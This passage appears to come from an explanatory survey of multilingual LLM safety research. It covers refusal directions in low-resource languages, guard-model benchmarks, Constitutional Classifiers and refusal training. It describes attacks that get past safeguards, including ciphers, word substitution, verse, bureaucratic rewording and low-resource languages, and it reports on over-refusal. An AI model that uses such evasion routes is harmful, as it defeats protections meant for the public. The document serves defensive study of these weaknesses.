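Low scores can't fully explain why Qwen fails to refuse harmful prompts. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts, and the system added the direction to each of those. Qwen still failed to refuse more than half of all the harmful Amharic prompts.

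### Did the models really answer?

Aziz and colleagues measured refusals, and their LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. The 43.9% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the models gave harmful answers to the other 56.1% of prompts. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. In a later test, native speakers found that Qwen often produced corrupted Amharic script. A model that can't write coherent Amharic can't write a refusal in it, even if it has recognised the harm.

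Qwen's Yoruba results are misleading in the opposite way. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, which makes it look much safer than in Amharic, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its Yoruba refusals seem to have had little to do with harm.

The size of the gap between recognising harm and refusing also depends on which judge decides what counts as a refusal. Llama refused 57.0% of the harmful Japanese prompts according to GPT-4o mini, and about 95% according to PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model. Wang and colleagues' figures imply 75% for Llama in Japanese with a third judge. The AUC doesn't depend on the judge, because it uses the labels that came with the prompts.

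### Contrary evidence from four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues found almost no trace of the English refusal direction in Twi, Hausa and Amharic, and little in Swahili outside one model. They built their dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question, then wrote a second version with more natural local wording.

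They computed the harmful-minus-harmless arrow separately for each language and measured how much of the English arrow it reproduced:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%.$$

In the invented example, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is 4 points in English and 2.5 in the other language, so the retained component is 62.5%. The real figures for the literal translations were far lower:

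| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

The localised versions gave similar results, never more than 3.2 points away from the literal ones.

A low positive figure is compatible with good separation. If every harmful prompt scored 0.2 and every harmless one scored 0, the retained component would be only 5%, but a researcher could still sort the prompts perfectly. The negative figures mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. That is harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts usually scored higher, with AUCs far above chance even in the weakest low-resource languages.

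Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in Amharic and Swahili, so different models or languages can't explain the conflict. Oppong and colleagues got a negative figure in three of those four model-language combinations. They used layer 16 of both models, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen. That difference might matter for Llama, but one layer seems unlikely to reverse the result for Qwen.

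The harmless prompts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues drew theirs from four collections, one each for English, Twi and Amharic, and one for both Hausa and Swahili. The Twi prompts came from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and may be largely ordinary sentences. If so, subtracting their average from that of the harmful questions would measure the difference between questions and statements as well as between harmful and harmless prompts.

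The choice of harmless prompts for comparison could change the result substantially. Suppose harmful prompts in the other language still score 1.5 and translated harmless instructions score −1, but harmless prompts from an unrelated collection score 1.6 because of their format. Using the unrelated prompts instead of the translated ones reduces the gap from 2.5 to −0.1 and the retained component from 62.5% to −2.5%, though the model treats the harmful prompts exactly as before.

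The harmful prompts differ too. PolyRefuse takes many of its prompts from AdvBench, which mostly contains blatant requests for help with crimes. Do-Not-Answer includes much milder prompts, such as a request for a chatbot to prescribe antidepressants, and these might score lower in any language. Rerunning LoDNA with translated harmless counterparts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

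Subtracting the same harmless average may also explain why the arrows for literal and localised prompts were so similar. Their cosine similarity was between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means the arrows point the same way. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the two versions as having much the same meaning. But if the harmless prompts come from a very different source, both arrows will mostly point away from that source, whatever the wording. Some localised prompts had also barely changed. In one Swahili pair, only the word for "fake" differed.

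The team also estimated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. The average was about 1%. This probably understates refusals, because a list of stock phrases could easily miss some of them. For example, when asked in Swahili for a fake bank account, Llama said that it couldn't open accounts. Aziz and colleagues counted Llama as refusing 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili.

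The two teams' conclusions differ less than their numbers do. Oppong and colleagues also suspect that models often understand a harmful request without connecting it to refusal. The teams disagree about whether such requests register on the direction that English uses. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, which covers Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, also describes a refusal mechanism that is present but fails to activate, and uses the English direction to restore refusal.

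It can be hard to tell from a model's reply whether it understood the request. Oppong and colleagues' main example of understanding without refusal is Mistral's reply to a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods. They call the reply coherent and say that the model clearly understood the request, but in a note beside the reply, they write that Mistral failed to understand one version and had only a limited understanding of the other.

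### Information that a researcher can read but the model may not use

If a researcher can sort prompts by their activations, the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses. As a simplified example, suppose a layer has only two activations. The model refuses whenever the first is above 2. The second reflects the subject of the prompt, so a researcher could use it to sort prompts by subject, but it has no effect on refusal.

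| Prompts | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | 0 | 0 |
| English, harmful | 4 | 3 |
| Other language, harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Other language, harmful | 0 | 3 |

The English arrow is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Harmful prompts score $0.8 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 3 = 5$ in English and $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ in the other language, while harmless prompts score 0 in both. The direction therefore separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in both languages, although harmful prompts score lower in the second.

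Removing the direction from the harmful English prompts turns $(4, 3)$ into $(0, 0)$, and the model stops refusing. Adding enough of it in the other language lifts the first number above 2, and the model starts refusing. These are the main results Aziz and colleagues reported for real models. But in the other language, the number that controls refusal is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so the model has no weak refusal signal there to strengthen, only some related information that it does not use.

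To help distinguish this case from the earlier example, in which the refusal signal was present but too low, a researcher could gradually add the direction to harmful and harmless prompts in the same language and note when the model starts refusing each. In the earlier example, the model would start refusing harmful prompts when the amount added was just over 0.5, and harmless ones when it was just over 3. In the two-number example, it would start refusing both at just over 2.5.

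Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model may recognise harm and still answer. A direction computed from English prompts will tend to mix the two, because the harmful English prompts are also the ones the model refuses.

The information might concern a prompt's subject rather than its harmfulness. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, a general collection of everyday instructions, so they differ from the harmful ones in subject as well as intent. A direction that responded to any mention of bombs or hacking would also separate the two sets, but it would give a high score to a harmless request to summarise a news report about a bombing. Aziz and colleagues also tried their classifier on harmful prompts from MultiJail and an Indonesian collection, but they again paired these prompts with the everyday instructions, so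 the tests don't rule out this explanation either.

A better test would use harmless questions that share the dangerous vocabulary, such as one about killing weeds beside one about poisoning a person. If the scores still separated harmful from harmless questions in Yoruba, the case that the model recognises harm there would be much stronger. Until then, it is safer to accept Aziz and colleagues' narrower claim that a complete absence of information about harmfulness can't explain many of the failures.

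### What goes on inside a model that reads verse

Qwen3 14B gave unsafe responses to 563 of the 1,200 poems that Sorokoletova and colleagues tested, but to only 125 of their 1,197 prose prompts. To find out why, they studied the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one.

They recorded the model's attention to each part of the prompt as it generated the first 50 tokens of its reply. They condensed this record into 72 numbers, each covering one stage of the reply, one group of layers and one type of token, such as figurative language, harmful content or punctuation. Then they trained simple classifiers on these numbers.

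One classifier distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others, which predicted whether the reply would be safe, were right for only 67.3% of prose prompts and 65.8% of poems. Always guessing "safe" would have been right for 53% of the poems, so 65.8% is only a little better. More flexible classifiers did not improve on these results.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 recognises the literary form, and that this recognition is largely separate from whatever leads it to refuse. But verse is easy to detect. The poems were much longer than the prose prompts, and attention to punctuation was the strongest clue to the format. Qwen3's attention evidently differs between poems and prose, but this doesn't show that the model recognises a poem by anything more than features like these.

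The weak result for safety doesn't show that the model missed the harm either. Attention is only one part of the computation, and the team suspects that the parts relevant to safety are elsewhere, such as in the activations researchers use to find refusal directions. The analysis also combined the attention of all 40 heads (separate attention units) in each layer into a single record, which may have hidden a signal that only a few heads carry.

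The test also could not have shown whether the model recognises harm in verse, because every prompt was harmful. The classifiers predicted what the model would do, not whether it recognised the harm. To test recognition, a researcher would need to write harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, each in prose and in verse, and score all four groups on the refusal direction.

If harmful poems scored above harmless poems but below harmful prose, verse would resemble the low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' account. If both kinds of poem scored the same, that direction, at least, would give no evidence that the model had recognised the harm. Either result seems possible, because the poems often replace explicit words with milder ones. If the score depends heavily on explicit words, harmful poems could score a little lower than harmful prose or as low as harmless poems.

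As a further experiment, Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking for a direction that represents verse itself and weakening it while the model reads a harmful poem. If the model then refused more often, the style would be part of the cause; otherwise, the missing words would be the more likely explanation.

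## Do separate filters close the gap?

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, a separate guard model can still block the exchange, whether the main model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. But most guards are language models too, so they may also fail to detect harm in unfamiliar wording.

### Checking the question, the answer or both

The owner of the fireworks shop could put one colleague at the entrance to ask customers what they want and another at the exit to check their bags. Similarly, a guard model can screen a user's message before it reaches the main model (an input filter), the answer before it reaches the user (an output filter), or both.

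An output filter has an advantage over an input filter when someone disguises a question and gets a plain answer, because it can check the answer without decoding the question. A request for instructions for making a poison may be hard to interpret if it is written in verse or coded wording, but the instructions themselves have to be clear enough to follow.

Suppose the main model answers every disguised request, the input filter misses 40% of the requests, and the output filter misses 20% of the harmful answers. If the errors are independent, 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, of the exchanges get past both filters. If the output filter fails only on exchanges that the input filter also misses, 20% get past both. Two filters trained on the same mostly English data could easily fail on the same Zulu exchanges, so multiplying their error rates may far underestimate how many exchanges get past both. Using two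 filters can also raise the number of false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless exchanges, the pair will block between 1% and 2%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested filters added to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, about 14% succeeded against the model's own refusals, 2% when an input filter was added, and 0.5% when an output filter was added too. The output filter therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had beaten the other two layers. It might have missed a smaller share on its own, since those attacks may have been the hardest to catch.

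### Guard models for many languages

Researchers usually score guards with F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags) and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A perfect guard has an F1 score of 1, or 100 on a percentage scale. The score depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set, so F1 scores from different test sets aren't comparable.

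Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained PolyGuard, a safety filter, on 1.91 million exchanges in 17 languages. About three-quarters were machine translations of an English dataset, and the rest were real conversations. On MultiJail, PolyGuard scored 93.9 in English and 86.4 in the other languages. Those include Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which were not among its 17 training languages. DuoGuard, another multilingual filter, fell from 89.2 in English to 41.8 in the other languages.

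*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives scores by language on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless text in 28 languages. These are some of them:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Korean | Languages not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 86.3 | 83.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
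| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |

WildGuard was the best of these guards in English and by far the worst in Arabic. Its weakness in Arabic may depend on the test material, because in a comparison reported in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) it scored 78.0 in Arabic and 82.2 in English. WildGuard also served as the judge in *Minionese*, the test of 18 languages, so its errors could have affected those results. Llama Guard 3 performed about equally badly in every language.

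A filter's definition of harm can affect its score as much as the language does. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard from Alibaba that can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. That difference is about as large as the loose-mode gap between the model's best listed language, Arabic (91.1), and its worst, Chinese (82.7).

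### Translated and native test sets

Kumar and colleagues translated English items for PolyGuard's own test set and kept the English safety labels. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish benchmark, points out that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine-translated data. A guard trained on translations may do well on other translations but still miss a threat in Polish slang.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models extract safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions, working in the original languages. The models then wrote requests that broke or complied with each rule, in 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately. The requests are native text only in the sense that nobody translated them, since machines wrote them. Five models supplied the labels, and native speakers agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time.

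The benchmark is useful for studying register because it contains plain violations and versions of them reworded as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. It also has harmless requests that mention the same dangerous subjects. The table shows how often some of the guards flagged each kind of request, and each guard's average time per item across all the test sets in the paper.

| Guard | Plain violations flagged | Reworded violations flagged | Harmless reworded requests flagged | Seconds per item |
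|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% | 0% | 0.33 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 67% | 21% | 2% | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% | 0% | 13.26 |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% | 97% | 19% | 1.46 |

The general-purpose guards in the first three rows lost most of their effectiveness when requests were reworded in bureaucratic language. An output filter wouldn't have made up for the loss. PolyGuard missed 79% of the reworded requests and 76% of the harmful answers to them. If it screened both requests and answers, about 60% of the exchanges would get through if its errors were independent, and up to 76% if they coincided.

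The guards' low scores on plain violations are less worrying, because many of the rules cover things a general guard isn't built to detect, such as skipping a legally required check on an AI system. The drop in scores from plain to reworded requests is better evidence that wording affects the guards, since the rules stay the same. But the rewording hides the request's aim as well as changing its register, so register may not explain the whole drop.

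BabelGuard, Zhao and colleagues' own model, had two advantages. Like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, it received the relevant rule with each request, while the other guards received only the request. The team had also trained BabelGuard on requests they generated from the same rules. When they held some rules back from training, an early version flagged 56% of the reworded violations of those rules without the rule in its input, and 72% with it.

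BabelGuard's F1 for reworded requests was similar across the 13 settings, from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Brazilian Portuguese. But each setting has its own requests, and all the languages have plenty of digital text. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) introduces a comparable policy benchmark for African languages, where general guards may well do worse.

### The same rules in English and Farsi

Some guards check text against rules that their operator writes, so the language of the rules could affect their decisions too. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested this with 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi. In one, an Iranian asks whether their parents can send money in cryptocurrency despite sanctions.

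Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered all 60 versions. Three guards then checked every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi. Only the policy's language changed, so the two results should have matched.

Glider, which scores answers on a five-point scale, changed its score by two points or more for 22 to 32 of each chatbot's 60 answers. FlowJudge, which also uses a five-point scale, did so for at most two. A third guard, based on GPT-5-nano, gives only a pass or a fail and changed its verdict on 10% to 21% of the answers. It failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi policy. A bilingual researcher passed all 30.

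Some of these changes could be random. The team ran the GPT-5-nano guard three times and the other two only once.

FlowJudge's stability across languages is also weak evidence that it is useful, because it gave nearly every answer high marks. A guard that does this will be consistent but of little use in any language. It rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers about 1.2 points above the researcher's average, compared with 0.4 points for the English ones.

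The guards also invented evidence, more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that didn't appear in it. The test used 30 questions and one human evaluator, so it can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a guard's explanation doesn't prove the guard understood the text.

The risks were often specific to asylum seekers. Advising someone to contact their home country's embassy seems harmless under a general safety policy, but it could expose a political refugee to persecution. Even a guard that recognises every word in Farsi could miss this risk.

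### Translate, classify or reason?

A company that wants to screen Bengali messages could translate them into English and use an English guard. WildGuard scores 93.9 in English but 17.3 in Arabic, so translating Arabic messages into English first could raise its score to around 93.9 if the translation preserved everything that mattered.

Kumar and colleagues found some indirect evidence that translation preserves harm. They had three speakers of each language judge whether 50 English items and their translations were harmful. Agreement between the majority labels for the originals and the translations was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Agreement among the speakers was only 0.46, so deciding what counts as harm was a bigger problem than translation. However, the items were originally in English, so they contained no Bengali slang to lose. The same people also judged both versions, which may have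 made their answers more consistent.

In practice, the company would translate in the other direction, from whatever its users type. The translator could miss local insults. It could also refuse to translate harmful text or soften it before it reached the guard, as can happen when testers translate prompts. Translation also adds delay, especially to an output filter, because the translator needs at least a phrase or a sentence before it can start. To measure the overall effect, a tester could run one guard on the original messages and another on their translations, then compare both sets of decisions with native speakers' labels.

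A multilingual classifier avoids the extra step by reading the original wording. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard each took less than a second per item. Such classifiers can still miss local meanings that were absent from their training data, and some do worse when a request mixes languages. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.56 on a set of code-switched requests, against 0.77 on MultiJail. PolyGuard scored 0.81 on the code-switched requests and 0.78 on MultiJail, perhaps because its training included real conversations as well as translations.

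The company could also use a guard that reasons about the request before deciding. The company might write rules that explain a local danger, such as the one about embassies, and the guard could apply them to wording it had never seen. In Zhao and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged far more reworded violations than the ordinary classifiers, but it took about 40 times as long as Qwen3Guard 8B. The team ran every guard with the same basic software on one graphics processor, so a commercial service would be faster, though the reasoning guard would probably still be slow compared with the classifiers.

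Reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. Across six older multilingual test sets, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 0.71 and PolyGuard 0.77. On the code-switched requests, they scored 0.63 and 0.81. The smallest version of YuFeng-XGuard, a guard designed around reasoning, averaged 83.6 in its developers' comparison, only a point above the smallest Qwen3Guard in loose mode. The benefit of reasoning probably depends on whether the hard part is applying a rule or understanding the language.

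### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A company could also check everything with a filter that uses little compute and keep the slow one for suspicious cases. Anthropic moved to this design in 2026, after starting with two separate filters.

Sharma and colleagues built the earlier system around a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers in every category. The team translated these into other languages, paraphrased them and recast them in the style of known attacks. They then trained an input filter and an output filter on these examples. They don't publish the full details, for security reasons.

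Training on more kinds of variation generally made the filters more robust. The team also tested the filters on 5,681 attempts built with attack methods and transformations that were not used in training. The model blocked over 95% of these attempts with the filters and 14% without them, so the filters evidently covered more than the wordings they had trained on.

An early prototype of the filters withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and required 23.7% more computation. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

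Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people attacked a protected model over seven days. One entry was a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The most successful methods included using ciphers and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

Such methods can defeat an output filter by disguising the answer as well as the question, so that the answer looks harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This can reveal what a substituted word stands for, but the classifier still could not decode a private code agreed elsewhere.

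They then reduced the computation needed in two steps. First, they had a small classifier screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The system averages the probe's score with the second classifier's.

The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

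| System | Serious failures | Attack attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are clear, and Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at about 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because serious failures were rare. If the first and last systems were equally robust, the last would still have no more than one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time by chance. The third system also did well in the official programme, but experts working outside it later found universal jailbreaks.

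Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 version and a different sample. Compared with the first system in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

An attack has to get past both filters when input and output are checked separately, but in a staged system it can succeed by getting past the first stage alone, because the second checks only what the first flags. If the first stage missed 40% of attacks and the second missed 20% of the rest, 52% would get through. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges even on weak evidence. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system refuses roughly one in 110 of those exchanges.

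### Missing results by language and register

A probe that readily flags harmful prompts in English may miss them in Swahili. In the open models that Aziz and colleagues tested, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on the refusal direction. Anthropic's probe has a different design and is applied to a different model, so it may not share this weakness. The main results for both generations of classifiers don't break down detection by language or register, although the training data varied in both.

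The overall refusal rate can't show whether the filters treat languages equally. If 1% of traffic were in Bengali and the system refused 3% of it, Bengali would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. That rate could still be 0.05%, even though the system would be refusing Bengali requests 60 times as often as the average.

Figures by language would be especially useful because translation may degrade a model's answers less than other disguises do. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that broke up requests and disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. On a different test, Anthropic's models kept most of their English score in Yoruba. A person who can get past a filter in Yoruba might therefore receive much better answers than someone using an elaborate code.

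The bureaucratic requests in BabelSafe are a start on testing register. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a newer compact guard aimed at jailbreaks and obfuscated text. There don't seem to be any public results for guard models on matched requests in verse, archaic prose or Latin. Running Icaro Lab's test prompts and some harmless poems through a guard on its own would fill part of that gap. This would follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to test the model and the product separately.

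## Can training extend refusals to other wordings, and at what cost?

A filter can stop a harmful answer after the main model produces it, but developers also want the model itself to refuse. They can train it on refusal examples in more languages, make it base its answers on an internal layer that represents meaning in much the same way in every language, or train it to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Each method addresses a different possible cause of failed refusals.

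### Adding refusals in more languages

The simplest method is to add Slovenian examples to a model's safety training. This should work if the model fails to refuse in Slovenian because that training contained little or no Slovenian.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They had language models write harmful questions in each language, then a refusal and a harmful answer to each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which shifts a model towards the preferred answer in each pair (here, the refusal) and away from the other.

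To see the effect of the new training clearly, they started from versions of the two models that rarely refused because other people had removed the refusal direction. They trained on four mixes of languages and tested each trained model on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe. All columns except the last are for the 70B model.

| Training mix | Examples | English | Polish | Slovak | Slovenian | Latvian | Average of 12 | 8B average |
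|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 57.3 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| All 12 languages equally | 34,668 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| English only | 2,889 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 19.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

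The 70B results mostly fit the simple explanation. Training on English examples alone cut the Polish rate from 88.9% to 2.1% but left rates of 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. The balanced mix brought both below 2%, but it also had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the improvement could come from the number of examples.

In the 8B model, the balanced mix had the highest average rate of unsafe answers of the four mixes, according to the table by Krasnodębska and colleagues, although their text says it had the lowest rates at both sizes. Training on English alone gave a lower average than the balanced mix with a twelfth of the data. When they trained the 8B model on one language at a time, English examples reduced unsafe answers in seven of the other eleven languages more than examples in those languages did. After training in Latvian, the model gave unsafe answers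 to 8.1% of Latvian requests and 35.0% of English ones. After training in English, the rates were 6.2% and 0.9%.

One possible reason is that the small model changed language. After English-only training, it replied far less often in the user's language when the request was in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. If it switched to English, it could use the refusals it had just learned, though a Slovak speaker might not understand them. Removing the refusal direction may also have left much of Meta's original safety training intact, and a few thousand English examples may have been enough to reactivate it. A model with no earlier safety training might need examples in many more languages.

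The balanced mix had little effect on general ability. On Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, it lowered the 8B model's average from 52.4% to 52.0% and the 70B model's from 73.0% to 72.7%. The quality of written answers changed more. The team gave the models 50 everyday writing tasks per language, such as polite requests, and had another model grade the results. The 8B model's fluency and correctness fell more in the lower-resource languages. The 70B model usually became more fluent but less correct, and its correctness also fell most in those languages.

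Every preferred answer in the training data is a refusal, so the data contains no examples of requests the model should answer. The main results don't measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Detecting harm at a shared layer

The second method assumes that the model already understands a harmful Swahili request but has learned to refuse mainly in the languages of its safety training. Developers could then use the model's existing understanding instead of collecting refusals in Swahili. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, do this in four steps:

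1. They translate a set of requests into several languages and record the model's activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, they calculate two silhouette scores, one for how well the activations cluster by request and one for how well they cluster by language. They choose the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most.
3. They train a small classifier to judge from the activations at that layer whether a request is harmful. The main model stays unchanged during this step.
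4. They train the main model to respond to the classifier's verdict. If the classifier detects harm, the system adds a short written note telling the model to refuse in the user's language.

Step 2 amounts to

$$L^* = \arg\max_l \left[S_{\text{request}}(l) - S_{\text{language}}(l)\right],$$

where $l$ is the layer. In the early and late layers, Swahili requests cluster with other Swahili requests. In the middle layers, each request lies close to its own translations. The chosen layer was 14th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 19th of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

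The team trained only in English, Chinese and Korean and tested in ten languages. The table compares LASA with KTO applied without the classifier. KTO is the ordinary preference training that LASA uses in step 4. Each figure is the unsafe-response rate in per cent, averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench.

| Model | Training | English | Korean | Swahili | Bengali | Average of 10 |
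|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 12.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 24.7 |
| | KTO | 0.5 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| | LASA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 6.5 | 12.0 | 71.0 | 39.5 | 18.8 |
| | KTO | 0.0 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| | LASA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 4.1 |

Swahili and Bengali were not in the training data. In Qwen, ordinary training barely changed the unsafe rate in Swahili, whereas LASA cut it by nearly three-quarters. In Llama, ordinary training produced most of the reduction, and LASA's advantage in Bengali was only one point. Judging by the rates, each test set probably had about 100 requests per language, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

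The Swahili result also depends on GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. When people checked 20 answers in each language, GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% (16 of 20) in Swahili. Twenty answers are too few to give a reliable error rate. Such errors probably can't explain the fall from 65% to 19%, but they make the exact figures doubtful.

Yang and colleagues also tested the classifier at Llama's final layer. The average unsafe rate was 8.0%, higher than with KTO and no classifier, which supports their idea that the middle layers hold information that transfers better between languages. The classifier was more accurate in Swahili when the model scored higher on Swahili exam questions, though the gains levelled off. LASA therefore offers little protection in a language that the model barely understands, but it can't give much harmful help in that language either.

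LASA slightly raised both models' average scores on general tests in languages other than English. Those tests cover exam questions, maths and conversation, and the safety tests use clearly harmful requests, so neither set of tests shows whether the classifier would flag a worried parent's Swahili question about poisonous plants.

### Reasoning about a written policy

The third method is based on the assumption that the model could work out what someone wants and which rule applies, but answers before doing so. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, the developer gives the model a written safety policy during training and has it reason about which parts apply to a request. The developer keeps the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer follow the policy, removes the policy from their prompts, and trains the model on them, so the model has to recall the rules and apply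 them itself.

In principle, this could cover many wordings at once, because the model can restate a request in plain terms before it checks the rules. The model might also refuse fewer harmless requests, since a policy can specify what to allow as well as what to forbid. But this approach can't help a model that misunderstands the language, and a request that gives a false purpose could also mislead the model's reasoning.

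OpenAI used the method for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the 20B version without any extra training, and its unsafe-response rate was no higher than 2% in any of the 12 languages, the best result among the open models they compared. However, it nearly always refused with the same short English sentence, whatever language the user wrote in. A Latvian speaker who asks about self-harm would get no useful support and may not know why the model refused.

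Other results suggest that reasoning helps. In the 2023 XSafety tests, telling ChatGPT to think in English first lowered its unsafe rate in other languages. The Grok models that reasoned before answering were also safer than those that didn't. Neither result isolates the effect of training on a safety policy. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same English requests, one to refuse directly and the other to reason about the policy first, then compare them in languages that the training left out. It would also record the extra computation, because a model that reasons before each answer is slower and costs more to run.

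### Verse, archaic style and code words

A method that works across languages may not work across styles. The gpt-oss model that did well in European languages gave unsafe answers to nearly a quarter of Icaro Lab's poems and well over half of the lab's later humanities items. Although those tests used different requests and judges, training the model to reason about a policy evidently didn't make it safe against disguised requests.

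The training data in Krasnodębska and colleagues' study includes requests written in slang, in dialect, as song lyrics and as if by people living in an ancient state. This could help a model cope with unusual styles, but the main results combine all the styles, so a large improvement on plain questions could hide a small one on lyrics. Many of the requests also don't follow their assigned style. A reviewer checked 100 examples per language and found the right style in 79 of the English ones and 61 of the Polish ones.

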